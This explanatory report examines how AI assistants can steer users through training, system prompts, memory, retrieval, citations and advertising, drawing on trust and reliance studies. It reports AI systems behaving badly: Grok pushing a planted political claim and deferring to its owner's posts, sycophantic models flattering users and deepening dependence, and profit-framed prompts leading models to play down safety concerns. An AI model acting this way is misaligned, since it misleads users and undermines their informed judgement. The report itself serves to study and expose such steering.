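# How AI assistants can use people's trust to steer them toward chosen sources and information

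## What steering is, and where an assistant's answer comes from

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions in conversation, often after searching the web. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and decides how to train, instruct and fund it. People now ask assistants many questions they once settled by comparing sources themselves, such as which laptop to buy or what a proposed law would do.

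Steering means shaping an assistant's answers so that users move toward a source, product or view that serves someone else's interest. That someone may be the provider, an advertiser, a government, or an outsider who has planted text where the assistant will find it. The audience is large. OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there.

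### One question, followed through

Before an AI assistant answers a question like "Which savings account should I open?", people and software have made a series of choices on the user's behalf, some of them months earlier.

An assistant's answer starts with the training of its language model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly, and then on conversations, rewarding the kinds of reply they want. A model trained on ten thousand pages about one big bank and forty about a credit union, for example, will probably have more to say about the bank when a user asks about savings accounts. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) argues that language models favour canonical, English-language and majority views because they reproduce the patterns of their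 training data. The later training more closely reflects what the provider wants, some of which is public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour that the company trains its models toward. But users cannot inspect the training text or the graded replies, and OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully match the document.

When a conversation opens, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or a business customer that the user usually does not see. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority: its own fixed rules and system messages come first, then messages from the developer (a business that has built something on the model), then the user's requests. Text from web pages has no authority, so the model should ignore commands in it. If a bank builds a help desk on an OpenAI model and tells it to recommend the bank's own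 accounts, the model should generally comply. OpenAI notes that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages" and that their goals may differ from the developer's.

Anthropic publishes part of this text for Claude. According to its *System prompts*, the company posts one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not post the versions for chats with search turned on, and a question about savings rates calls for a search because the rates change often. Still, the public part shows how direct an instruction about sources can be. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, checked every Claude prompt on record and found that the one for Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to contain web addresses outside the company's own sites. The prompt lets Claude refer people who ask about illegal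 drugs to DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki, three sources of harm-reduction advice. Here a provider is openly directing users to sources it chose. Nothing in the prompt suggests that Anthropic profits from this, but a provider could use the same kind of instruction to direct users to three banks.

An assistant's answer can also draw on memory, the facts and preferences it stores about a user and applies in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can use past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If someone mentioned in March that they were saving for a house deposit, the assistant might favor accounts with easy withdrawals when they ask about savings in December. Users often want this, but an outsider who managed to change the memory would also change later answers. OpenAI offers a summary of what ChatGPT remembers,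 and a list of personal sources may appear under a reply, but it warns that the summary can omit details and the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

Retrieval is the step in which the assistant fetches documents, usually from the web, to base its answer on. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search companies, reads the first results and may then send narrower queries. Memory and approximate location can affect these queries. A request for nearby restaurants can become a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco if the user once mentioned being vegan and living there. A question about savings might become "best easy-access savings account" or "best one-year fixed rate", and the two searches would return different banks. OpenAI's help page mentions no way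 for the user to review the queries behind a particular answer.

The system must then select from the results it retrieves. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results using "multiple factors" intended to help users find relevant, reliable information, and that no website is guaranteed a place. A site that blocks OpenAI's crawler is excluded before ranking begins. Users may be able to open a panel of cited sources and other relevant links, but they cannot see how ChatGPT weighed the factors or why it chose one bank's page over another's.

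The model then writes the answer, choosing which account to put first, what tone to describe it in, and whether to keep the warning that the attractive rate lasts only six months. The user sees only the finished answer, not the alternatives. Small standing instructions can matter a good deal at this stage. For example, the Claude prompt that Willison examined calls for focused, concise replies with brief disclaimers, which is reasonable for readability but can also affect how many warnings are kept. Steering is also hardest to catch in the wording, since every sentence in favour of a mediocre account can be true.

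Citations let the user trace an answer back to some of the pages behind it. In its developer documentation, OpenAI requires anyone who displays web results to end users to make inline citations clearly visible and clickable. But the visible citations may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the number of relevant pages that search-connected assistants read with the number they cited. It estimated the probability that an answer had at least one missing citation, and how many were missing when it did. For three families of models, the probability was 10.5%, 70.3% and 99.3%. Gemini had the middle figure, with about three missing citations per query overall, or roughly four per query that had any missing. Each additional page read raised the expected number of uncited pages by 13%. These are estimates for systems of mid-2025, and current ones may behave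 differently. A missing citation is not evidence of steering, since the uncited page may have merely repeated a cited one. But a user who opened every link under the answer could still have missed a page that shaped it.

Last, an ad may appear beside the answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label each ad as sponsored and keep it visually separate, and says that ads do not influence the answers. It chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions with the conversation and the user's past chats and ad clicks. During the test it barred ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", giving health, mental health and politics as examples, so it is unclear whether ads were allowed near a question about savings. Users can see the label and find out why they got a particular ad, but they have to rely on OpenAI's word that the answer would have been the same without advertisers,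 because they cannot check this.

### Steering, error and persuasion

Suppose the assistant recommends Bank B, which pays 3.5% interest, when Bank A pays 4% on the same terms. A user with $10,000 in the account earns about $50 less a year, but the size of that loss isn't enough to tell why the assistant recommended Bank B.

The answer could be an error if the assistant relied on an old page that gave Bank A's former rate. It could be unintended bias if the assistant consistently favours large banks because of its training text. It could be open persuasion if the assistant argues that Bank B has the better app and the user, who can see both rates, decides that is worth $50. It is steering if the answer favours Bank B because that serves Bank B, the provider, or whoever arranged it.

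Manipulation is narrower than steering. It is influence that works by hiding its purpose or bypassing a person's judgement. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) contrast it with rational persuasion, which generally respects people's autonomy because it gives them reasons. They single out cases where an assistant subverts a user's deliberation in a non-transparent way that can be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. They also note a dispute over whether manipulation must be covert, and claim only that it commonly is. A bank's branded help desk that recommends the bank's accounts is steering customers, because the recommendation serves the bank, but it is not manipulative as long as customers know whose help desk it is.

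Gabriel and colleagues define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. In their example, a traveller dying of thirst meets someone who has plenty of water and charges a very high price for it. The traveller is better off for buying, but the seller has still exploited them. Three conditions matter in judging whether an assistant's steering exploits trust. The user relies on the answer, meaning that they act on it, whether or not they would report trusting the assistant. They cannot see how the selection came about, and someone else's interest guides it.

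All three conditions hold for the savings account if Bank B secretly pays the provider for recommendations and the user opens the account without looking further. If the user doesn't rely on the answer, they treat it as one tip among several, look at a comparison table and go to Bank A. The provider has still attempted something objectionable, and the next customer may be less careful, but it has not exploited this one. If the user relies on the answer but it opens with "Bank B pays us to recommend it", they have an advertisement, which may be persuasive but which they can discount. The user has to be able to notice the disclosure, so placing it three menus deep would not be enough. Gabriel and colleagues treat awareness of influence as a matter of degree. If there is reliance and concealment but no payment, and a stale web page produces the same recommendation, the user loses the same $50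 because of a mistake. Fresher data would fix that, but a ban on secret commissions would not.

In practice, the condition about interest is the difficult one, because an interest can guide an answer without anyone intending it. Gabriel and colleagues point out that manipulation can result from a badly specified training objective or from a design meant to keep users engaged. A workable test is whether the answer would have been different without the interest. If Bank B stopped paying and the assistant kept recommending it just as often, the payment probably didn't guide the choice. Applying the test requires a baseline, an estimate of what users would have seen or chosen without the steering, and outsiders seldom have one. In a middle case, a provider discovers that an accidental bias brings in money and decides to keep it. It seems right to call the bias steering from then on.

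Providers' own rules define unacceptable steering somewhat differently. OpenAI instructs its models never to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis or omission. This rule covers the assistant's own agenda, which leaves a good deal of room for other people's. A developer may override the default of objectivity, and OpenAI gives the example of a business that has the model argue against affirmative action to users who may not know about the instruction. However, OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, and in ChatGPT itself the model must not let third-party customisation introduce biases that undermine informed opinion, a concern close to the human right to hold opinions without interference.

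### A page of links and a single answer

A traditional search engine answers the savings question with a ranked list that shows each source's address, so a reader can trace a claim to the page it came from. A composed answer merges several pages into one paragraph and often moves the references to a menu that few people open. Pattison and colleagues argue that replacing the list with such an answer turns a search engine from a ranking system that people can contest into an "answer authority". They add that outsiders cannot inspect the model's workings, or the company's data and methods, to learn why one fact surfaced and another did not.

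One reply is that search was never neutral. Search engines have always ranked results, they sell placement, and the search engine optimisation (SEO) industry exists to push pages up the list. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay from early 2026 by a security expert and a data scientist, puts Google's advertising revenue since 2001 at more than $1.6 trillion and describes results pages full of spam sites and paid placements that sometimes look just like ordinary results. A search for the best savings account, for example, often turns up "top ten" lists from sites that earn a commission on each sign-up. Pattison and colleagues accept much of this and expect a similar optimisation industry to grow up around AI answers.

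The reply is right that commercial pressure existed before chatbots, but it is weaker on what the user can see. Someone who clicks a sponsored link still has the other results on the screen, perhaps including Bank A. A composed answer shows the alternatives only if the text mentions them. It can also favour one option through an adjective or a missing caveat, whereas a ranked list could do so only through position and a short extract. Conversation also lets an assistant tailor its answer to the user's concerns. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI tells advertisers that people arrive with clear goals and explain what matters to them. If a user worries about locking money away, the assistant can address exactly that worry in a way that favours Bank B. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* compares the move from search results to conversation to the difference between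 reading a textbook and talking with its author.

The two formats overlap. Google's AI Overviews appear above ordinary links, and a ChatGPT user can open the sources or ask for five savings accounts in order of interest rate. Pattison and colleagues also argue that the effort of searching helps people find better information, which is plausible, but they do not measure it. The difference between the formats is clearer for anyone trying to check up on the provider. Search results also vary between users, but an assistant's answer can depend on months of remembered conversation and on rewritten queries. A journalist who asks the same savings question from a new user account may therefore get Bank A and never learn that other people were sent to Bank B.

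## Measuring how far users trust the assistant

A steered answer does little harm if nobody acts on it, so judging the problem requires knowing how readily people believe what an assistant tells them. Use is easier to measure than trust. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. Some 42% use them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, and another one in ten weren't sure whether they had.

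Trust is harder to infer from the survey. Among all adults, 28% said chatbots make them better informed and 5% said less informed, which means that more than half of users see a benefit. Yet about six in ten adults lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Adults under 30 are more pessimistic than older adults about what AI will do to society, even though they use ChatGPT far more. These answers are compatible because someone can distrust OpenAI as a company and still accept what ChatGPT says about a savings rate, since checking is inconvenient and the answer is usually fine.

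### Stated trust and reliance

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an assistant, or they can watch what people do with its advice. The first gives stated trust, usually a score on a questionnaire. The second gives reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common set-up, borrowed from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. If the researcher knows which recommendations are wrong, two fractions follow:

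- Overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given
- Underreliance = correct advice rejected ÷ correct advice given

Measuring overreliance alone is not enough, because a person who rejects all of the assistant's advice has no overreliance but also gets no use out of the assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore treats reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

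In an example with invented numbers, a hundred people use assistant A and another hundred use assistant B. Each person gets ten recommendations about savings accounts, eight right and two wrong, so each assistant gives 800 right recommendations and 200 wrong ones.

| Invented figures | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated trust (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Right advice accepted, out of 800 | 720 | 760 |
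| Wrong advice accepted, out of 200 | 150 | 60 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 75% | 30% |

People say they trust assistant A less than assistant B, but they accept A's wrong advice two and a half times as often. This could happen if A is on the phone's home screen and offers nothing to compare its answer with, so people accept the answer despite their distrust. B might list the competing rates, which makes people trust it more and also lets them catch its mistakes. Judged by a trust survey, B would seem the greater danger. The overall acceptance rate is nearly as misleading, at 87% for A and 82% for B, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

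Real data can mislead in the same way. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode 30.5% of all its advice. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so the override rate alone is not evidence of healthy scepticism. Participants followed about 61% of the wrong advice (overreliance) and overrode about 28% of the correct advice (underreliance). Between two of the interface designs, overreliance rose from 56% to 65% while underreliance fell from 32% to 23%, which means people became more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad.

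*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes handing an AI system a decision that the person should not have delegated. Such delegation is harder to score, but it matters for steering because a user who asks "which account should I open?" leaves more of the decision to the assistant than one who asks for a list of rates.

People's stated trust is still somewhat related to their behaviour. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six tricky multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was wrong about half the time. Participants had a web search button and could use any other source, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Those who reported more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it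 was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with roughly double the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so the task may have influenced their replies.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes users will sense a bad answer and check it elsewhere.

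### Where the trust comes from

A fluent, friendly manner can raise trust even when the content is absurd. The most direct evidence comes from Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026). The researchers told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received a reply containing false information and rated how credible it was. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

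The experiment crossed two levels of conversational style, low and high, with four verification conditions, making eight groups of about 60 people each. One condition had no verification tool, and another showed a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. In the third, participants had to click a button to check the reply before they could continue, and in the fourth, clicking it was optional.

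Users trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanistic, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. When the chat feels more human, people are less inclined to assume this, and they become somewhat less cautious. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the warning icon lowered trust only among people who clicked to check, and that nearly half did so when they had the option.

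Because every reply was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also raises trust in true replies, which would be a benefit. It also measured what people thought of a claim without asking them to choose a treatment. When the button was optional, the people who clicked it may have been those who already had doubts. The compulsory button avoids that problem.

Yazan and colleagues used a measure closer to behaviour, which was whether people agreed with a chatbot's answers. Their warm chatbot gave the same facts as the neutral one, but it opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional language. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. This result is tentative, however, because the effect of warmth across right and wrong answers together missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

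Confident wording is another part of fluency. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Multiplying that rate by how often a model was overconfident gave the chance that someone would rely on a confident error, which was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but there is less reason to expect the 65% to fall because it measures people's behavior.

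Users also trust an assistant more when it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were surer afterwards that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

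In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that in the live chat, trust in the sycophantic model's capability and reliability was 8% higher, and trust in its integrity 9% higher, than for the non-sycophantic version. Stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher. These are modest effects from one conversation, on models from 2025 and earlier. It matters more for steering that participants called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other one, so they apparently didn't recognise the flattery. In one of the other experiments, the effects on judgement were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

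The evidence on remembered details is indirect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Most participants who could choose a response style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. An assistant that recalls a user's house deposit nine months later could plausibly make the user feel understood too, but remembering the deposit could also improve its advice. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep the recommendation the same, add or remove the remembered detail, and count how many people accept the recommendation when it is wrong.

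The evidence on visible citations is better. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024, broadly matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read nine answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. The wording was the same for everyone, but the presentation differed between six groups. One group saw a plain AI answer, and another saw the text as an ordinary search result. The other four saw the AI answer with either reference links, coloured highlighting of uncertain statements, a line on how many users had found it helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a score from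 1 to 7.

| Change in presentation | Effect on trust, in points on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Reference links added to the plain AI answer | +0.091 |
| One broken or irrelevant link, compared with all valid links | −0.021 (not significant) |
| Uncertainty highlighting added | −0.157 |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted, compared with certain ones too | −0.338 |
| Helpfulness line added | +0.018 (not significant) |
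| Low helpfulness figure, compared with a high one | −0.213 |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.043 (not robust) |

The gain in trust from links is tiny, about 1.5% of the scale's range. More worryingly, when Li and Aral replaced one reference with a dead or irrelevant page, trust in the answer barely fell, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a drop much larger than 0.05 points. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones. Similarly, in Yazan and colleagues' browser records, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited.

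Li and Aral's broader finding, that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, is less certain because it rests on the difference of 0.043, which was no longer significant in their own randomisation check. The corresponding difference in willingness to share an answer with a friend, 0.141 points, remained significant. These results date from spring 2024, when AI answers in search were new to most people.

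*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier controlled experiment in which source citations went with less overreliance, whereas explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. This needn't conflict with Li and Aral, who measured stated trust. Like assistant B in the invented example, an assistant with citations can seem more trustworthy while its misleading answers are also easier to detect. Detecting them depends on people opening the links and on the pages containing something that would change their minds. A link to Bank B's own page about its savings account would be valid but might not contain anything like that.

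The effect of a familiar brand on trust has been argued for more than it has been measured. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that AI answers gain credibility by appearing inside search engines, email and document editors that people already trust. That sounds right, but Li and Aral can't confirm it because all their answers came from Google. The Pew figures fit a weaker claim, that people are more likely to use AI in a familiar product, whether or not they trust it more. Among US adults, 24% use Google's Gemini, 17% use Microsoft's Copilot and 14% use Meta AI, all of which are built into products people already had, while 6% use Claude. A proper test would show people the same wrong answer under several logos and compare how much they trust it.

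A record of being right is the best reason to trust an assistant, but its effect on trust is hard to isolate. Frequent users trust chatbots more in both Li and Aral's data and Yazan and colleagues' data, but people who trust a tool also use it more. Yazan and colleagues found that a correct answer to the first question had no significant effect on how likely participants were to agree later. However, one answer is a very short record, and participants who didn't check it had little way of knowing it was correct.

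### Why a good record is not enough

Much of the trust that people place in assistants is deserved. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong and started with a collection of known failures, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write harder ones. Distrust can also lower accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in about 64% of trials, but would have scored 75% if they had accepted all the advice. As assistants improve, the case for accepting their answers without much thought gets stronger, and someone who checks every answer is probably wasting time.

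This seems correct for ordinary error, but it doesn't hold for steering, because accuracy is an average over all questions and outside parties have a stake in only a few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user asks 1,000 questions in a year and somebody has a stake in 20 of them. The assistant answers 98% of the other 980 correctly and gives the wrong recommendation on all 20. Its overall accuracy is 96%, compared with 98% for an unsteered assistant of the same ability, and no user will notice the difference. If the user has learned from this record to accept 95% of the assistant's recommendations, they will accept about 19 of the 20 steered answers.

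An outside tester could also miss them. A random sample of 100 of those questions would contain two steered ones on average, and would have about a one in eight chance of containing none. If any did turn up, the tester might well attribute them to ordinary error.

The record is also built on questions where users tend to notice mistakes, such as when a recipe fails or a piece of code won't run. Someone who opens an account at Bank B and never sees Bank A's rate gets no such evidence about the assistant, and may even count the answer as another success. A provider with a valuable reputation may not risk it for a commission on savings accounts, but a high score on general knowledge doesn't test the provider's incentives.

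Testers therefore have to measure overreliance separately on questions where someone has something to gain. For some of these questions, the tester can fix the right answer in advance and use the fraction defined above unchanged. For example, if the user wants the highest rate on given terms and Bank A pays 4%, then 3.5% at Bank B is wrong. Other questions, such as which newspaper's account of a strike to read first, have no answer key, so the tester has to compare people's choices with a baseline.

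## Steering from inside: owners, advertisers and governments

The people who run an assistant are best placed to exploit its good record. A provider can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, filter the replies and pay for some sources rather than others. The provider's owner can order any of this, a government can demand it, and a business customer can add its own instructions. Advertisers get only what the provider agrees to sell them. An answer that suits one of these parties doesn't prove that anyone meant to steer users, and the evidence of intent varies a good deal among the known cases.

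### Grok and its owner's views

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, replies to people publicly on Musk's social network, X, so anyone can see its failures. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) lists several from that year, including references to "white genocide" in South Africa, posts praising Adolf Hitler and a series of insults to Polish politicians.

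The South African episode is the clearest case of steering through a system prompt. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up South Africa under unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. So at least one person with access intended to steer users. Musk has made similar claims about South Africa, which raised suspicion that he was behind the change. xAI did not name the person responsible, and its explanation doesn't establish whether the edit reflected the owner's wishes or one employee's.

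Grok's Hitler posts in July look more like the unintended result of an instruction. xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The change of tone was deliberate, but xAI apologised for the posts and withdrew the instruction.

Later that month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a contested subject. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it should look for xAI's or Musk's. If that is right, nobody wrote an instruction to defer to Musk, and the behaviour came out of training. Musk's views still guided those answers, apparently because he owned the company. xAI changed the prompt once the behaviour became public, but a company that wanted the bias could have left it in place.

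*Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints a Grok 4 system prompt that xAI deployed, which includes the line "Trust your own knowledge and values". xAI presumably wanted to stop Grok from looking itself up on the web. But a model gets its values from training, which xAI also controls. Tanya Goodin, who runs the advisory firm EthicAI, told Index on Censorship that there is "some evidence" that xAI adjusted Grok to fit Musk's views, which seems a fair assessment.

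A prompt can also bias answers when its author has no particular answer in mind. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested system prompts with ordinary business language about maximising profitability. None of the prompts told the models to ignore safety concerns, but the models accepted expert reassurances that they would otherwise have questioned, rated problems as less severe and recommended escalation less often. These were safety and compliance decisions inside companies, so it is a guess that a bank's assistant would show the same bias when advising customers about savings accounts. If it did, the bank would benefit even though nobody there had asked for the bias, and checking the prompt for improper instructions would not reveal it.

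### State censorship

Intent to steer is easier to show when a government writes it into its rules. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and Index on Censorship reports that Chinese officials have tested language models for those values and for criticism of the government.

A provider can comply by training the model differently or by filtering its replies. In early 2025, users of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek's app could see a filter working. The assistant would start to answer a politically sensitive question, and then a refusal would replace the text. This kind of filter is separate from the model, so people who download the model and run it on their own computers avoid the filter but still get any slant from its training.

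The slant from training is a more serious problem for users than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. The slant is also harder to attribute. A model trained on Chinese websites learned from text that was already censored, so it could leave out an event even if its developer did nothing to suppress it. The state's purpose is public, but tracing a particular omission to a particular decision still requires a comparison with another model or training set.

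### Sources the provider pays for

Several publishers license their articles to AI companies. In December 2023, OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer announced a deal that lets ChatGPT summarise and link to articles from titles such as Politico and Bild, including some behind a paywall. OpenAI later signed agreements with other publishers, including the Financial Times and News Corp.

When an AI provider pays publishers for material, the money flows in the opposite direction from advertising, but the provider still has an interest in using what it paid for. Adweek reported in 2024 that OpenAI's pitch to publishers offered partners priority placement in chats. That would be a deliberate preference, and users asking about a strike or an election would have no obvious way to know about it. However, the pitch is weak evidence of how ChatGPT ranks sources now.

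A partner's articles might appear more often even if the assistant doesn't favour them. OpenAI's search leaves out sites that block its crawler, so a newspaper with a licence has fewer competitors. To isolate a preference, a researcher would have to track a partner's share of citations before and after the deal, and compare it with the share of a similar newspaper that has no deal but doesn't block the crawler.

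### From conversation to advertisement

Providers document advertising better than any other form of inside influence. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In its illustration of the format, a user planning a potluck dinner gets some tips, with a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit below them.

ChatGPT first checks whether the user is eligible for ads. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the company shows no ads on its Plus, Pro and business plans, or to users whose stated or predicted age is under 18. That leaves adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

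According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system then writes search queries based on the conversation and computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what the conversation is about. It looks for ads with similar embeddings, using an index that finds near matches without comparing every ad. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also use signals from other chats.

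Advertisers have only loose control over this matching. They write "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant, such as "people cooking for a large group". *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) puts the limit at 280 characters per hint. OpenAI warns that hints are not exact-match keywords and guarantee nothing. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers also cannot see which queries matched their ads, because OpenAI's system writes the queries and the company does not share them.

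Next, a language model trained for this task reads the chat and picks candidates from the ads that the search found. Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model considers several turns of the conversation. A remark about a vegetarian guest three messages earlier could presumably count against a beef kit. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad. Filters then apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.

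An auction, rather than the language model, determines which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" without giving the formula. In the usual version, the auctioneer multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest weighted bid wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. Suppose one company bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8. The weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second company wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click. The weighting makes it expensive to show people an irrelevant ad, but it does not favour the better or cheaper product among relevant ones.

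Finally, the system can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, the ad appears below the reply with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, description and image. EconoTimes adds that another model writes an introduction for each placement, which the company describes as neutral. The introduction is worth watching because OpenAI's software writes it to accompany a paid message.

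### A business that grew tenfold in five months

The pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service tool for advertisers and the option to pay per click. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that US advertisers could by then also reach logged-out users, although the February test had covered only logged-in users. In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 more countries.

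At the end of that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised revenue at $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. By October there were over 100,000 advertisers, and EconoTimes reported that they were spread across 89 countries. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that these two outside ad-technology firms were helping to sell space that would otherwise go empty.

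An annualised figure projects the current pace over a full year, so OpenAI had not actually collected $1 billion. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar each per year. This is a small sum to risk a reputation for, which supports the view that OpenAI currently has little reason to tamper with answers. But the revenue could grow a lot, and the temptation to tamper would grow with it.

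OpenAI's incentives also depend on how advertisers pay. If they pay for views, OpenAI earns the same whatever the answer above the ad says, but if they pay for clicks, it earns more from an answer that leaves the reader inclined to buy. Axios (2026) noted that most campaigns now use cost-per-click or outcome-based bidding. This gives OpenAI a financial incentive to adjust answers to raise clicks, but it doesn't show that anyone there does so.

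### The promise of independent answers

To back its promise that ads do not influence answers, OpenAI keeps its advertising services, models and code separate from the system that writes replies. If the ad side fails, the answer still arrives. On OpenAI's podcast, the executive Assad Awan called ads "visually and technically separate" from answers, as Search Engine Land reported in *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. Stellar Moments, a site that summarised the podcast, adds that the model has no information about which ad is on the screen, and will say so if asked, unless the user presses a button to ask ChatGPT about the ad.

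This is a stronger safeguard than a promise to be fair, since an ad the model never received can't lead it to favour the enchilada kit in its potluck tips. But outsiders have to take most of it on trust.

| What OpenAI says | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Ads carry a label and appear apart from the answer | Visible on the screen |
| A separate system supplies the ads | Browser traffic shows separate ad objects, but not how OpenAI's servers produced them |
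| The answering model does not receive the ad | Not visible, because only OpenAI sees the model's full input |
| OpenAI optimises answers for helpfulness to the user | Not visible, because the training rewards are private |
| Ads do not change the answers | Testable only by comparing many answers with and without ads |

A technical write-up summarised by AI Beat (2026) found that ads reach the browser in the same data stream as the answer, mixed in with the text but packaged as separate objects. This fits OpenAI's description, but the stream would look the same if the answering model had also read the ad.

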